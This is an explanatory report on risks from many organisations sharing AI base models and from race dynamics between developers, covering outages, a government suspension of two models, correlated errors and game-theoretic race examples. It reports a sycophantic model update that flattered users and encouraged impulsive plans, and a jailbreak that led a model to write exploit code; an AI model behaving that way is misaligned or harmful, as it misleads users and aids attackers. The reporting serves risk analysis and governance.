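# Governing dependence on shared AI models and the race between AI developers

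## What are model monoculture and an AI race?

Model monoculture and AI racing are two risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that arise between organisations. In a model monoculture, many organisations rely on the same AI model, or on models that behave alike, so a single flaw can make them all fail at once. In an AI race, the companies that build the most capable models advance faster than they would if the same rules bound them all, because each fears losing its lead. A bank or an AI company can be careful with its own AI and still be part of a monoculture or a race.

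### How a base model reaches its users

Both risks begin with the base model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products and services run. Much of the literature calls it a foundation model. The company that trains it is the developer, and those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires its general knowledge from vast amounts of data. In fine-tuning, which is optional, someone refines it for a particular use, such as answering customers or writing code.

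According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most firms outside the AI industry lack the expertise, time and computing power to pre-train a model, so they use models that others have pre-trained. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, summarising the competition authority's findings, notes that a company can work with a developer to enhance an existing model, use a ready-made plug-in, or buy access through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which its own software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Some developers also release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that a model learned in training so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

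AI models often reach users through companies other than the developer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot. One organisation provides the base model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and knowledge of the business. The customer's use then personalises the answers. Each party sees and controls only the part it manages.

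The deployer, at the end of the chain, is an organisation that uses a base model for its own work, either directly or inside a product it has bought. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes one such chain under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. A developer supplies a model to, say, a bank, which builds recruitment software on it. A human resources department uses the software, and job applicants receive the decisions. The department relies on the software's maker for the information it needs to explain a rejection to an applicant, and the maker relies on the developer.

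Companies sometimes don't disclose even the name of the model behind their product. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2 under its own brand without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after employees of Kimi examined the product, and a co-founder of Cursor then conceded that the omission had been a mistake. Cursor had around 50,000 business customers at the time. Few of them can have known that Cursor accessed the model through a hosting company, Fireworks, according to a statement from Kimi that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. Nothing suggests that the arrangement harmed anyone, and Kimi described it as an authorised partnership. Until this came out, however,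 a customer who wanted to avoid relying on one base model for everything would not have known that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

Asking deployers what they use only partly solves the problem. The Financial Stability Board found that when financial firms modify a model they bought, some list it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". A firm that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a vendor's "model" is a single trained model or several combined with ordinary software. Developers also disclose less about the use of their models across the economy than about any other subject, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites a 2024 index of developers' openness.

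### Monoculture and concentration

The term monoculture comes from farming, where one pest can destroy an entire field sown with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened it to systems that are merely similar because their makers used the same components, such as training data or a base model. This report uses the wider sense, so model monoculture here means that many deployers rely on the same base model or on models that behave alike. Models from different developers can be related because developers routinely use existing models to write, label and filter the training data for new ones (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Model Maps*). A deployer that switches brands may therefore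 keep some of the same flaws.

Monoculture can arise without conspiracy or bad judgement, because few decision-makers have the means to build their own systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes, and a model that is good for one employer is probably good for the next. The worry is correlated failure, where failures of separate organisations coincide more often than they would by chance, whether through an outage, a security hole or the same wrong answer. One form of this is systemic exclusion, which a creditworthy person suffers if every lender in a country rejects them, rather than just one. The name "monoculture" comes from a comparison with crops, which does not prove that any of this is harmful on balance, as Hedden and Raghavan rightly insist in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026).

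Market concentration, in which a few suppliers serve most deployers, is different from monoculture. One can occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing because they tend to occur together.

A market can be concentrated without being a monoculture. Hiring software has a few major vendors. One of them, HireVue, had 700 companies as customers in 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who add that a vendor could customise its algorithm for each client. If a dominant vendor trained a separate system for every employer on that employer's own records and criteria, the market would be just as concentrated, and an outage at the vendor would still affect every client. But an applicant rejected by one system would have a fresh chance with the next.

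Colleges in the United States come close to the opposite case. Between five and ten prominent vendors sell them algorithms for managing enrolment, but an analyst quoted by Bommasani and colleagues calls the vendors' methods "markedly similar". The same student may therefore do badly with all of them. Open-weight models allow a more extreme version. A thousand firms could download one model and run it on their own machines, and no supplier could cut them off or raise the price. The Financial Stability Board rightly counts this independence from particular providers as an advantage of open-weight models, but the firms would still share every mistake the model makes. Counting suppliers to measure a sector's exposure would therefore give the wrong answer in both examples, with the error in the second running in the opposite direction to the error in the first.

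### Two developers who would both rather slow down

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because its rivals may get ahead. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, can each race by developing models at full speed, or slow down to a pace that safety research can match. Using invented figures, each earns 50 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it captures most of the market and earns 80, while the other earns 20. But if either races, there is a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe that destroys the earnings of both, so each developer's expected earnings are four-fifths of these figures.

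| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 40, B 40 |

A does not know what B will do, so it considers both possibilities. If B slows down, A earns 64 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 40 by racing and 16 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and B, whose position is the same, reaches the same conclusion. They both race and expect 40 each, although both would prefer the 50 they could have had by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, would leave each of them 10 better off, a result neither can achieve alone.

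The example assumes that A's restraint does not reduce the danger while B races, because the danger comes from whichever developer is further ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption in its formal model of a race. If A could reduce the danger by slowing down while B raced, it would have a stronger reason to do so, but it would still lose market share.

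Whether a developer gains by racing alone depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance rises from one in five to one in two, a developer that races alone expects 40, which is less than the 50 it gets when both slow down. A would then slow down if it were sure that B would too. If it is not sure, it still has reason to race, because if B races, A expects 25 by racing and only 10 by slowing down. With these figures, once the chance of catastrophe passes three in eight, the developers face a trust dilemma, in which they may race because they doubt each other but are no longer tempted to exploit each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a dispute over which of the two dilemmas better fits rival states. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and two developers who estimate it differently may believe they are in different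 dilemmas.

Real developers also choose repeatedly and can watch each other, which gives them chances to show restraint that a single choice does not. Still, the basic problem is familiar in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask any company to slow down at that time. The reason, according to experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was that no company can credibly slow down alone without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals.

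### What the two risks have in common

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not count. The usual example is a factory that saves money by letting its smoke drift over a town. Monoculture and racing are both externality problems, although the harm to others is not easy to see in either case.

In the race, suppose the catastrophe would also cost the rest of the world 1,000. If B has slowed down and the chance of catastrophe is one in five, A gains 14 by racing, while people outside both companies bear an expected loss of 200. A developer that looks only at its own earnings ignores that loss. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms behave this way, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they counted any of society's losses. If either company is already racing, the other can truthfully say that its own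 speed adds nothing to the danger.

As an example of monoculture, suppose two lenders use separate models that each wrongly reject 10 in every 100 creditworthy applicants. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, both lenders reject the same creditworthy applicant in only 1 of every 100 cases. When one lender switches to a better model that wrongly rejects only 8 in 100, the share rejected by both falls to 0.8 in 100. But when the second lender adopts the same model, both make the same mistakes, and the share rises to 8 in 100. Each lender had good reason to switch, since it now wrongly rejects fewer applicants, but eight times as many creditworthy applicants as at the start are rejected by both. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a related point about decision-makers, whose choices can become worse as a group when they all adopt an algorithm that is more accurate for each one alone.

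A test of the model would not have revealed this, because it would give the same result, 8 wrongful rejections in 100, whether one lender or every lender in the country used the model. An audit of either lender would find an improvement. To see the problem, someone has to compare both lenders' decisions, and normally no one has both sets of records. The philosopher Kathleen Creel remarks in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that software providers may not know that their systems all fail the same people.

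Inspecting one developer can reveal more, including whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether the company follows its own safety procedures. But the pressure to hurry comes from competitors, so a developer that learns exactly how large the danger is still faces the same incentives. In a monoculture, a deployer usually cannot see what it contributes to a system-wide failure, whereas a developer in a race may clearly see its contribution and still feel unable to stop.

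### Who can act above the single organisation

Several kinds of institution have a wider view, or wider powers, than a single deployer or developer. Sector supervisors, such as banking regulators, can question all the firms in their field and compare the answers. In finance, the Financial Stability Board coordinates this work internationally, though its decisions are not binding. Competition authorities study how few suppliers a market has and how easily customers can switch. They also police agreements between rivals, including any agreement between developers to slow down. Legislatures can impose duties on every company in their jurisdiction at once. Groups of companies can set common standards, share information about failures or promise one another restraint. Insurers that cover many deployers have reason to care whether one fault could lead them all to claim at once, and can set their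 prices and conditions to reflect that risk. States can negotiate with each other about developers that no single legislature can reach.

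## How does a shared model make many organisations fail at once?

Sharing a base model may not make organisations fail more often, but it tends to make them fail on the same day. If a hundred organisations each rely on AI for an essential task, and each one's AI fails on 1% of days, the group averages one failure a day, however many models it uses.

If the hundred organisations use unrelated models, their failures are spread out over time. None of them fails on 37% of days. Five or more fail on the same day about once in ten months, and ten or more about once in 36,000 years. If they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, all hundred fail together on one day in 100, or three or four times a year, and none fails on the other days.

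Real groups fall somewhere in between, but even a little sharing can make every organisation fail on the same day. If only a tenth of each organisation's failures came from a shared model, all hundred would fail together on one day in a thousand, or about once in three years. Each organisation would see the same 1% failure rate in its own records, however many of its failures came from the shared model.

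A hundred failures on one day do more harm than a hundred spread over several months when the organisations could otherwise stand in for one another. If one hospital's booking system breaks down, patients can go to another hospital, unless every hospital's system has broken down too. The timing would hardly matter if each failure only kept an organisation's own staff idle for a day.

At least five kinds of event could make many organisations that share a model fail on the same day. They differ in how fast they reach everyone and in whether anyone would notice.

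| Route | Trigger | Speed | Would users notice? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | An outage, a legal order or a supplier's decision | Minutes to hours | Yes, at once | Several real cases |
| Shared blind spot | A case that the model gets wrong | Nothing spreads; the flaw is there from the start | Often not | Tests of models, and argument |
| Model update | The developer changes the model | Hours to days | Perhaps, after some days | A real case in one very large product |
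| Reusable weakness | Someone finds a way round the model's safeguards | As fast as the method circulates | Often not | Real weaknesses; argument for attacks on many products |
| Similar reactions | News that many systems read together | Possibly seconds | They would see the effect, but not the cause | Simulations |

### Loss of access

Most deployers access a base model on someone else's servers, so a fault there affects all of them at once. At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. According to OpenAI, full service wasn't restored until 3 pm the next day, more than 15 hours later. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of API requests failed. Most requests still succeeded, so this outage was milder than the total failure in the calculation above.

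A shorter incident, on the night of 2 June 2026, lasted about two and a quarter hours. OpenAI (2026) traced it to a configuration change that overloaded infrastructure shared by several services. Some ChatGPT users could not log in, and API responses slowed down. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rejected requests with the error code normally used when a customer has sent too many, so some users may have looked for the fault in their own software.

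An outage also affects organisations that use AI for different kinds of work. Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) make this point about banks' credit scoring and fraud detection, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A credit-scoring tool and a fraud-detection tool would rarely make the same mistake, but both would stop working if their shared supplier had an outage.

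Keeping a second model in reserve helps only if it does not depend on the same things as the first. In August 2026 an outage at Anthropic affected four of its Claude models at once, according to Business Today's *Claude faces outage*, so customers could not escape it by switching between those four. A rival developer's model may not help either. Exame's *Claude fora do ar?* (2025) reported that ChatGPT and Claude both became unstable on 18 November 2025 after a failure at Cloudflare. Both developers used Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors.

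Reserves can also fail because too many people turn to them. On 12 November 2026 an outage disrupted Microsoft 365, the office software, for more than five hours. It broke the links through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's services connect to customers' Microsoft accounts, and the truck maker Workhorse Group postponed its quarterly results by four days, according to *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands* (2026). Microsoft runs two network gateways so that one can take over from the other. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had moved its meeting software's traffic from one gateway to the other about 15 hours earlier, and that the extra load helped bring the second gateway down. Something similar could happen with AI if many deployers chose the same reserve model, because an outage at their first supplier would send all their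 requests to the second at once.

The next day, Claude had two outages. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that the first lasted two hours, and users had trouble logging in. The second lasted about two and a half hours, and the API also ran poorly. Anthropic did not attribute the outages to Microsoft's troubles.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

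A government can also cut off a model that is working normally. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified weaknesses in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

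Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive required Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

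CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Customers therefore lost access partly because of a legal order and partly because of how Anthropic chose to obey it, and they had no say in either.

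Anthropic complied but argued that the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a model that, by its account, hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every other model the company had tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The government's side is harder to judge because the letter, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos, but only anonymous sources support this.

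The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

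Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Mythos 5 remained limited to organisations that the US government had vetted.

The damage seems to have been small. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Lagarde*, reported that Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said in October that the episode had passed without visible disruption to the financial system. But both models had been available for only three days, so few deployers can have built anything essential on them, and deployers could still fall back on Anthropic's older models. The case is good evidence that one letter can take a model away from all its users almost overnight, but we can infer little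 from it about what would happen if the model were two years old and half the banks in a country used it to check payments.

Switching to another American developer might not have helped either. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although this delayed a launch rather than removing a model already in use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies now need to consider whether to check AI users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, Americans could have kept their access, but users in Europe would still have lost theirs.

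### A shared blind spot

The same wrong answer from many products is much harder to notice than an outage, especially when organisations use those products to check one another.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing assistant, a pharmacy's checking software and an insurer's review tool all run on the same base model, which wrongly treats certain pairs of medicines as safe to take together. Each tool misses 1 dangerous pair in 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the same pair in only 1 case in 8,000. Because they share the model's mistakes, all three miss the same 1 in 20, and the pharmacy's and insurer's checks add nothing to the patient's protection.

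The flaw is present from the day each organisation adopts the model, so it doesn't have to spread between them, and any case of the kind it affects will trigger it. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, explains why people tend to miss it. They normally treat agreement between separate checks as a sign that the answer is right, but a shared blind spot makes the checks agree on a wrong answer. Using one AI model to grade another's answers, which is common practice, has the same problem if both have the same gaps. In the example, doctors would probably learn of the mistake from patients who fell ill, and a doctor who saw one such patient would have little reason to suspect that the same thing was happening elsewhere.

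The evidence so far comes from tests and argument. Researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute regarded the danger as largely theoretical in mid-2025. It now cites such research but describes no incident in which one blind spot harmed many organisations. This is only weakly reassuring, because an error that passes every check may never be recorded as an error.

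### An update that changes behaviour everywhere

When a developer replaces a model with a new version, every product that automatically uses the latest version changes with it, even though the deployers have done nothing. They tested the old version, so their results no longer describe the system they are running.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such update. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

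Tests before the release had not caught this. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It believes that several changes, which had each looked like an improvement alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It also did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company whose employees relied on ChatGPT that weekend would have had no particular reason to check its answers more closely.

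OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT and does not mention any effect on products that other companies had built on the model. It therefore shows that one change reached a huge number of people within two days, but not that an update caused many deployers' products to fail. Deployers would also be less exposed when the developer lets them keep using an older version until they have tested the new one.

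Some faults take months to appear. According to ITPro, the defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 came from an update in July. Microsoft had released the update gradually, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, until heavier traffic coincided with reduced server capacity. The defect was in networking software, but an AI model update could easily have a similar flaw that appears only with an unusual kind of request. Every user might have switched to the new version before the flaw appeared.

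### One weakness, many products

Users sometimes find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If many products pass their users' requests to the same model, a jailbreak that works on one product may work on the others. It won't work everywhere, because some deployers add their own filters, but an attacker can look for the products with the weakest ones.

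Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In its account of Fable 5's return, it distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range, and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. None of these criteria directly counts the products that run on the model, so two equally effective jailbreaks would score the same even if one affected ten deployers and the other ten thousand.

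The faster people share a weakness and automate its use, the sooner it does harm. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors the financial system, warns that for cyberattacks in general, the time between a first attack and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, according to The Brussels Times. Deployers would often notice late, if at all, because the product keeps working and returns no error, and anyone who knows how to exploit the weakness has good reason to keep quiet.

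Sharing a model also makes repair faster. After the report from Amazon's researchers, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Every user of Fable 5 got this protection automatically, along with its side effect of blocking harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The developer of an open-weight model could not install such a repair in all the copies that people have already downloaded.

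These weaknesses are real, and researchers keep finding them. In the Fable 5 case, however, all of the model's users suffered because the government reacted to the discovery of one weakness, not because anyone had exploited it to attack them. By Anthropic's account, nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

### Similar reactions to the same news

Systems that share a model can also do harm when each acts reasonably. Suppose many investment firms let AI trade for them, and a worrying report appears about a large company. Because the models are similar, they interpret the report in a similar way and sell. The price falls and triggers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell a share once it drops below a set price. These sales push the price down further, and the models react to that too. Each firm could give a sensible reason for its own sale.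 People watching the market would see the fall at once, but they might not guess that the sellers had a model in common.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested part of this idea. They first asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented situations. They then set aside the part of each model's trades that simply responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. If those remaining trades were unrelated between models, they would cancel out in a large group. If they are correlated, the variance of their average is

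(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remaining trades, and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join, but the second stays the same however many there are. The hundred organisations at the start of this section are the two extreme cases, with ρ at 0 and at 1. For the seven models, the part that never shrinks was 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Even a very large group of such traders would therefore have about half the variance of one trader. The correlation was also stronger between more capable models.

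The researchers then put AI traders into a simulated market for a single asset, alongside others who traded at random. Each simulation used only one AI model. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely the more of them there were. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments in every round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42 and 68%, depending on the model.

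This shows that a shared model can steady a market or disturb it, depending on whether the information its users share is correct. But the size of the error was largely due to the study's design, which was more uniform than a real market would usually be. All the comments gave the traders the same advice, to rely on the lower value. Every AI trader read the same comments, and there were no human investors to buy when the price fell too low.

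*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds measured decisions of language models into a simulated market to find out how many such traders it takes for correlated selling to become a crash. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls simultaneous selling by similar AI traders plausible, but notes a lack of studies of how many of them together affect markets at scale. There may be little to study so far. The Brussels Times reported that in a survey Lagarde cited, only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations.

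## How similar are the mistakes of different models?

A backup model helps only when the first model fails and the backup does not, and how often that happens depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models, mostly by giving them the same test questions, and most found more overlap than chance would produce. They disagree about how much of the overlap is due to similarities between the models and how much is due to some questions being hard.

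### Measuring shared mistakes

When two models both get a question wrong, they may give different wrong answers or the same one. Suppose the right dose of a medicine is 10 mg. If one model recommends 20 mg and another 50 mg, anyone who compares their answers will see that at least one is wrong. If both recommend 50 mg, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as whether to grant a loan, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

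Error correlation measures how often two models are both wrong, compared with what chance would produce. If the models get shares p₁ and p₂ of all cases wrong, it is

(P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong p₁p₂ of the time. The correlation between their mistakes would then be 0, and it is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases.

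Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong, and both are wrong on 5%. Unrelated mistakes would coincide in only 1% of cases, so the correlation between their mistakes is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. If a deployer uses the second model as a backup, and someone always notices when the first is wrong, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would fall to 1%.

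Real models are close to this example. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 recent models from nine developers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of four standard tests and 0.38 on a harder test. Asking the same model again is a much poorer safeguard than asking a different one. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.80 between repeated attempts by one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. With the 10% error rates above, a backup with a correlation of 0.80 would leave 8.2% of cases wrong, compared with 4.8% for a correlation of 0.42.

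Researchers usually measure how often two models give the same wrong answer by taking the questions both got wrong and counting how many of their answers match. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match one time in three.

Models can easily exceed this baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two attract an eighth each, two unrelated models would give the same answer 59% of the time when both are wrong.

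### How often models give the same wrong answer

Research on this question began before today's language models. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues suggested that systems built from the same data or base models would tend to fail the same people. A year later Connor Toups and colleagues, whose work Stanford HAI describes, tested nine commercial systems, three each for analysing text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. On every task, all three systems succeeded or all three failed more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already served correctly.

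*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. When both models were wrong, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

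One pair of models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, made almost identical mistakes. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on these they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Buying from both companies would have given a deployer practically no extra protection against wrong answers.

The average of 60% on Helm is harder to interpret, because models with nothing in common would produce almost exactly the same figure if they chose one particular wrong option in three-quarters of their wrong answers, as in the example above. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, which their measure ignores. However, the reason both models chose the same wrong option matters little to a deployer that uses one model to check another.

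The figure was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared mistakes, but these may not be the only cause. Chen found that when models of unequal quality vote, the weaker ones can outvote the best. Across all 455 possible groups of three among the 15 models, a vote on the harder test was right 10 percentage points less often, on average, than the group's best member.

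Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, compared with 50% for two models that are right half the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjusted for accuracy with a measure of the form

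(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the measure used by Goel and colleagues, a value of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean more agreement. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

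The researchers also had nine models grade other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The effect was smaller but still clear after the researchers allowed for the graded models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as right on 71% of the questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as right on 67%. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

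### Errors in forecasts and ratings

Different models can also make similar errors when they estimate probabilities instead of choosing from a list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models estimated how likely each event was, and Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

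This method exaggerates the similarity because both errors depend on the same outcome. If one forecaster answers 50% to every question and another always answers 40%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1 because both vary only with the outcome, even if neither forecaster knows anything about the events or the other's forecasts. The figures for people come from earlier research, so they are a fair comparison only if those researchers calculated the correlation in the same way. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how likely the events were, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

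Kim and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They hand-labelled 450 of the 1,800 combinations and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the person who rated a CV was unusually harsh, every model would seem too generous, which would raise the correlation even if the models had nothing in common.

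### Capability or a shared developer?

In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, a deployer would have gained little protection from shared mistakes by buying its second model from a different developer. More capable models traded more alike, but whether two models shared a developer made no statistically clear difference. Together, capability and a shared developer explained 48 to 58% of the differences in correlation among the 21 pairs of models, depending on the measure of capability. However, each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could have strongly influenced the result.

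Kim and colleagues studied far more models and found that both factors mattered, but to different degrees on their two main sets of questions. The table shows how much each factor added to the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer, with the other factors held constant. "More accurate" means that both models' accuracy was one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) above average.

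| Factor | Helm, 71 models | Hugging Face, 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both models more accurate | 13.5 percentage points | 5.0 percentage points |
| Same company | 2.2 percentage points | 6.6 percentage points |
| Same basic architecture | Not available | 7.6 percentage points |

On Helm, where many of the models are commercial products, the similarity of two models' mistakes depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture mattered more, probably because the site holds many modified versions of the same open-weight models.

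Chen's results also suggest that using models from different developers helps only a little. On the mix of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

A deployer that uses the best model and keeps the second-best as a backup may therefore choose two of the most similar models on the market. Nobody has established why capable models resemble each other. Spiro suggests that developers train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to make models helpful. But high accuracy alone may also produce this similarity. A very accurate model gets the easy questions right, so nearly all its mistakes are on hard questions, where other accurate models are likely to fail too.

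### When every model is wrong

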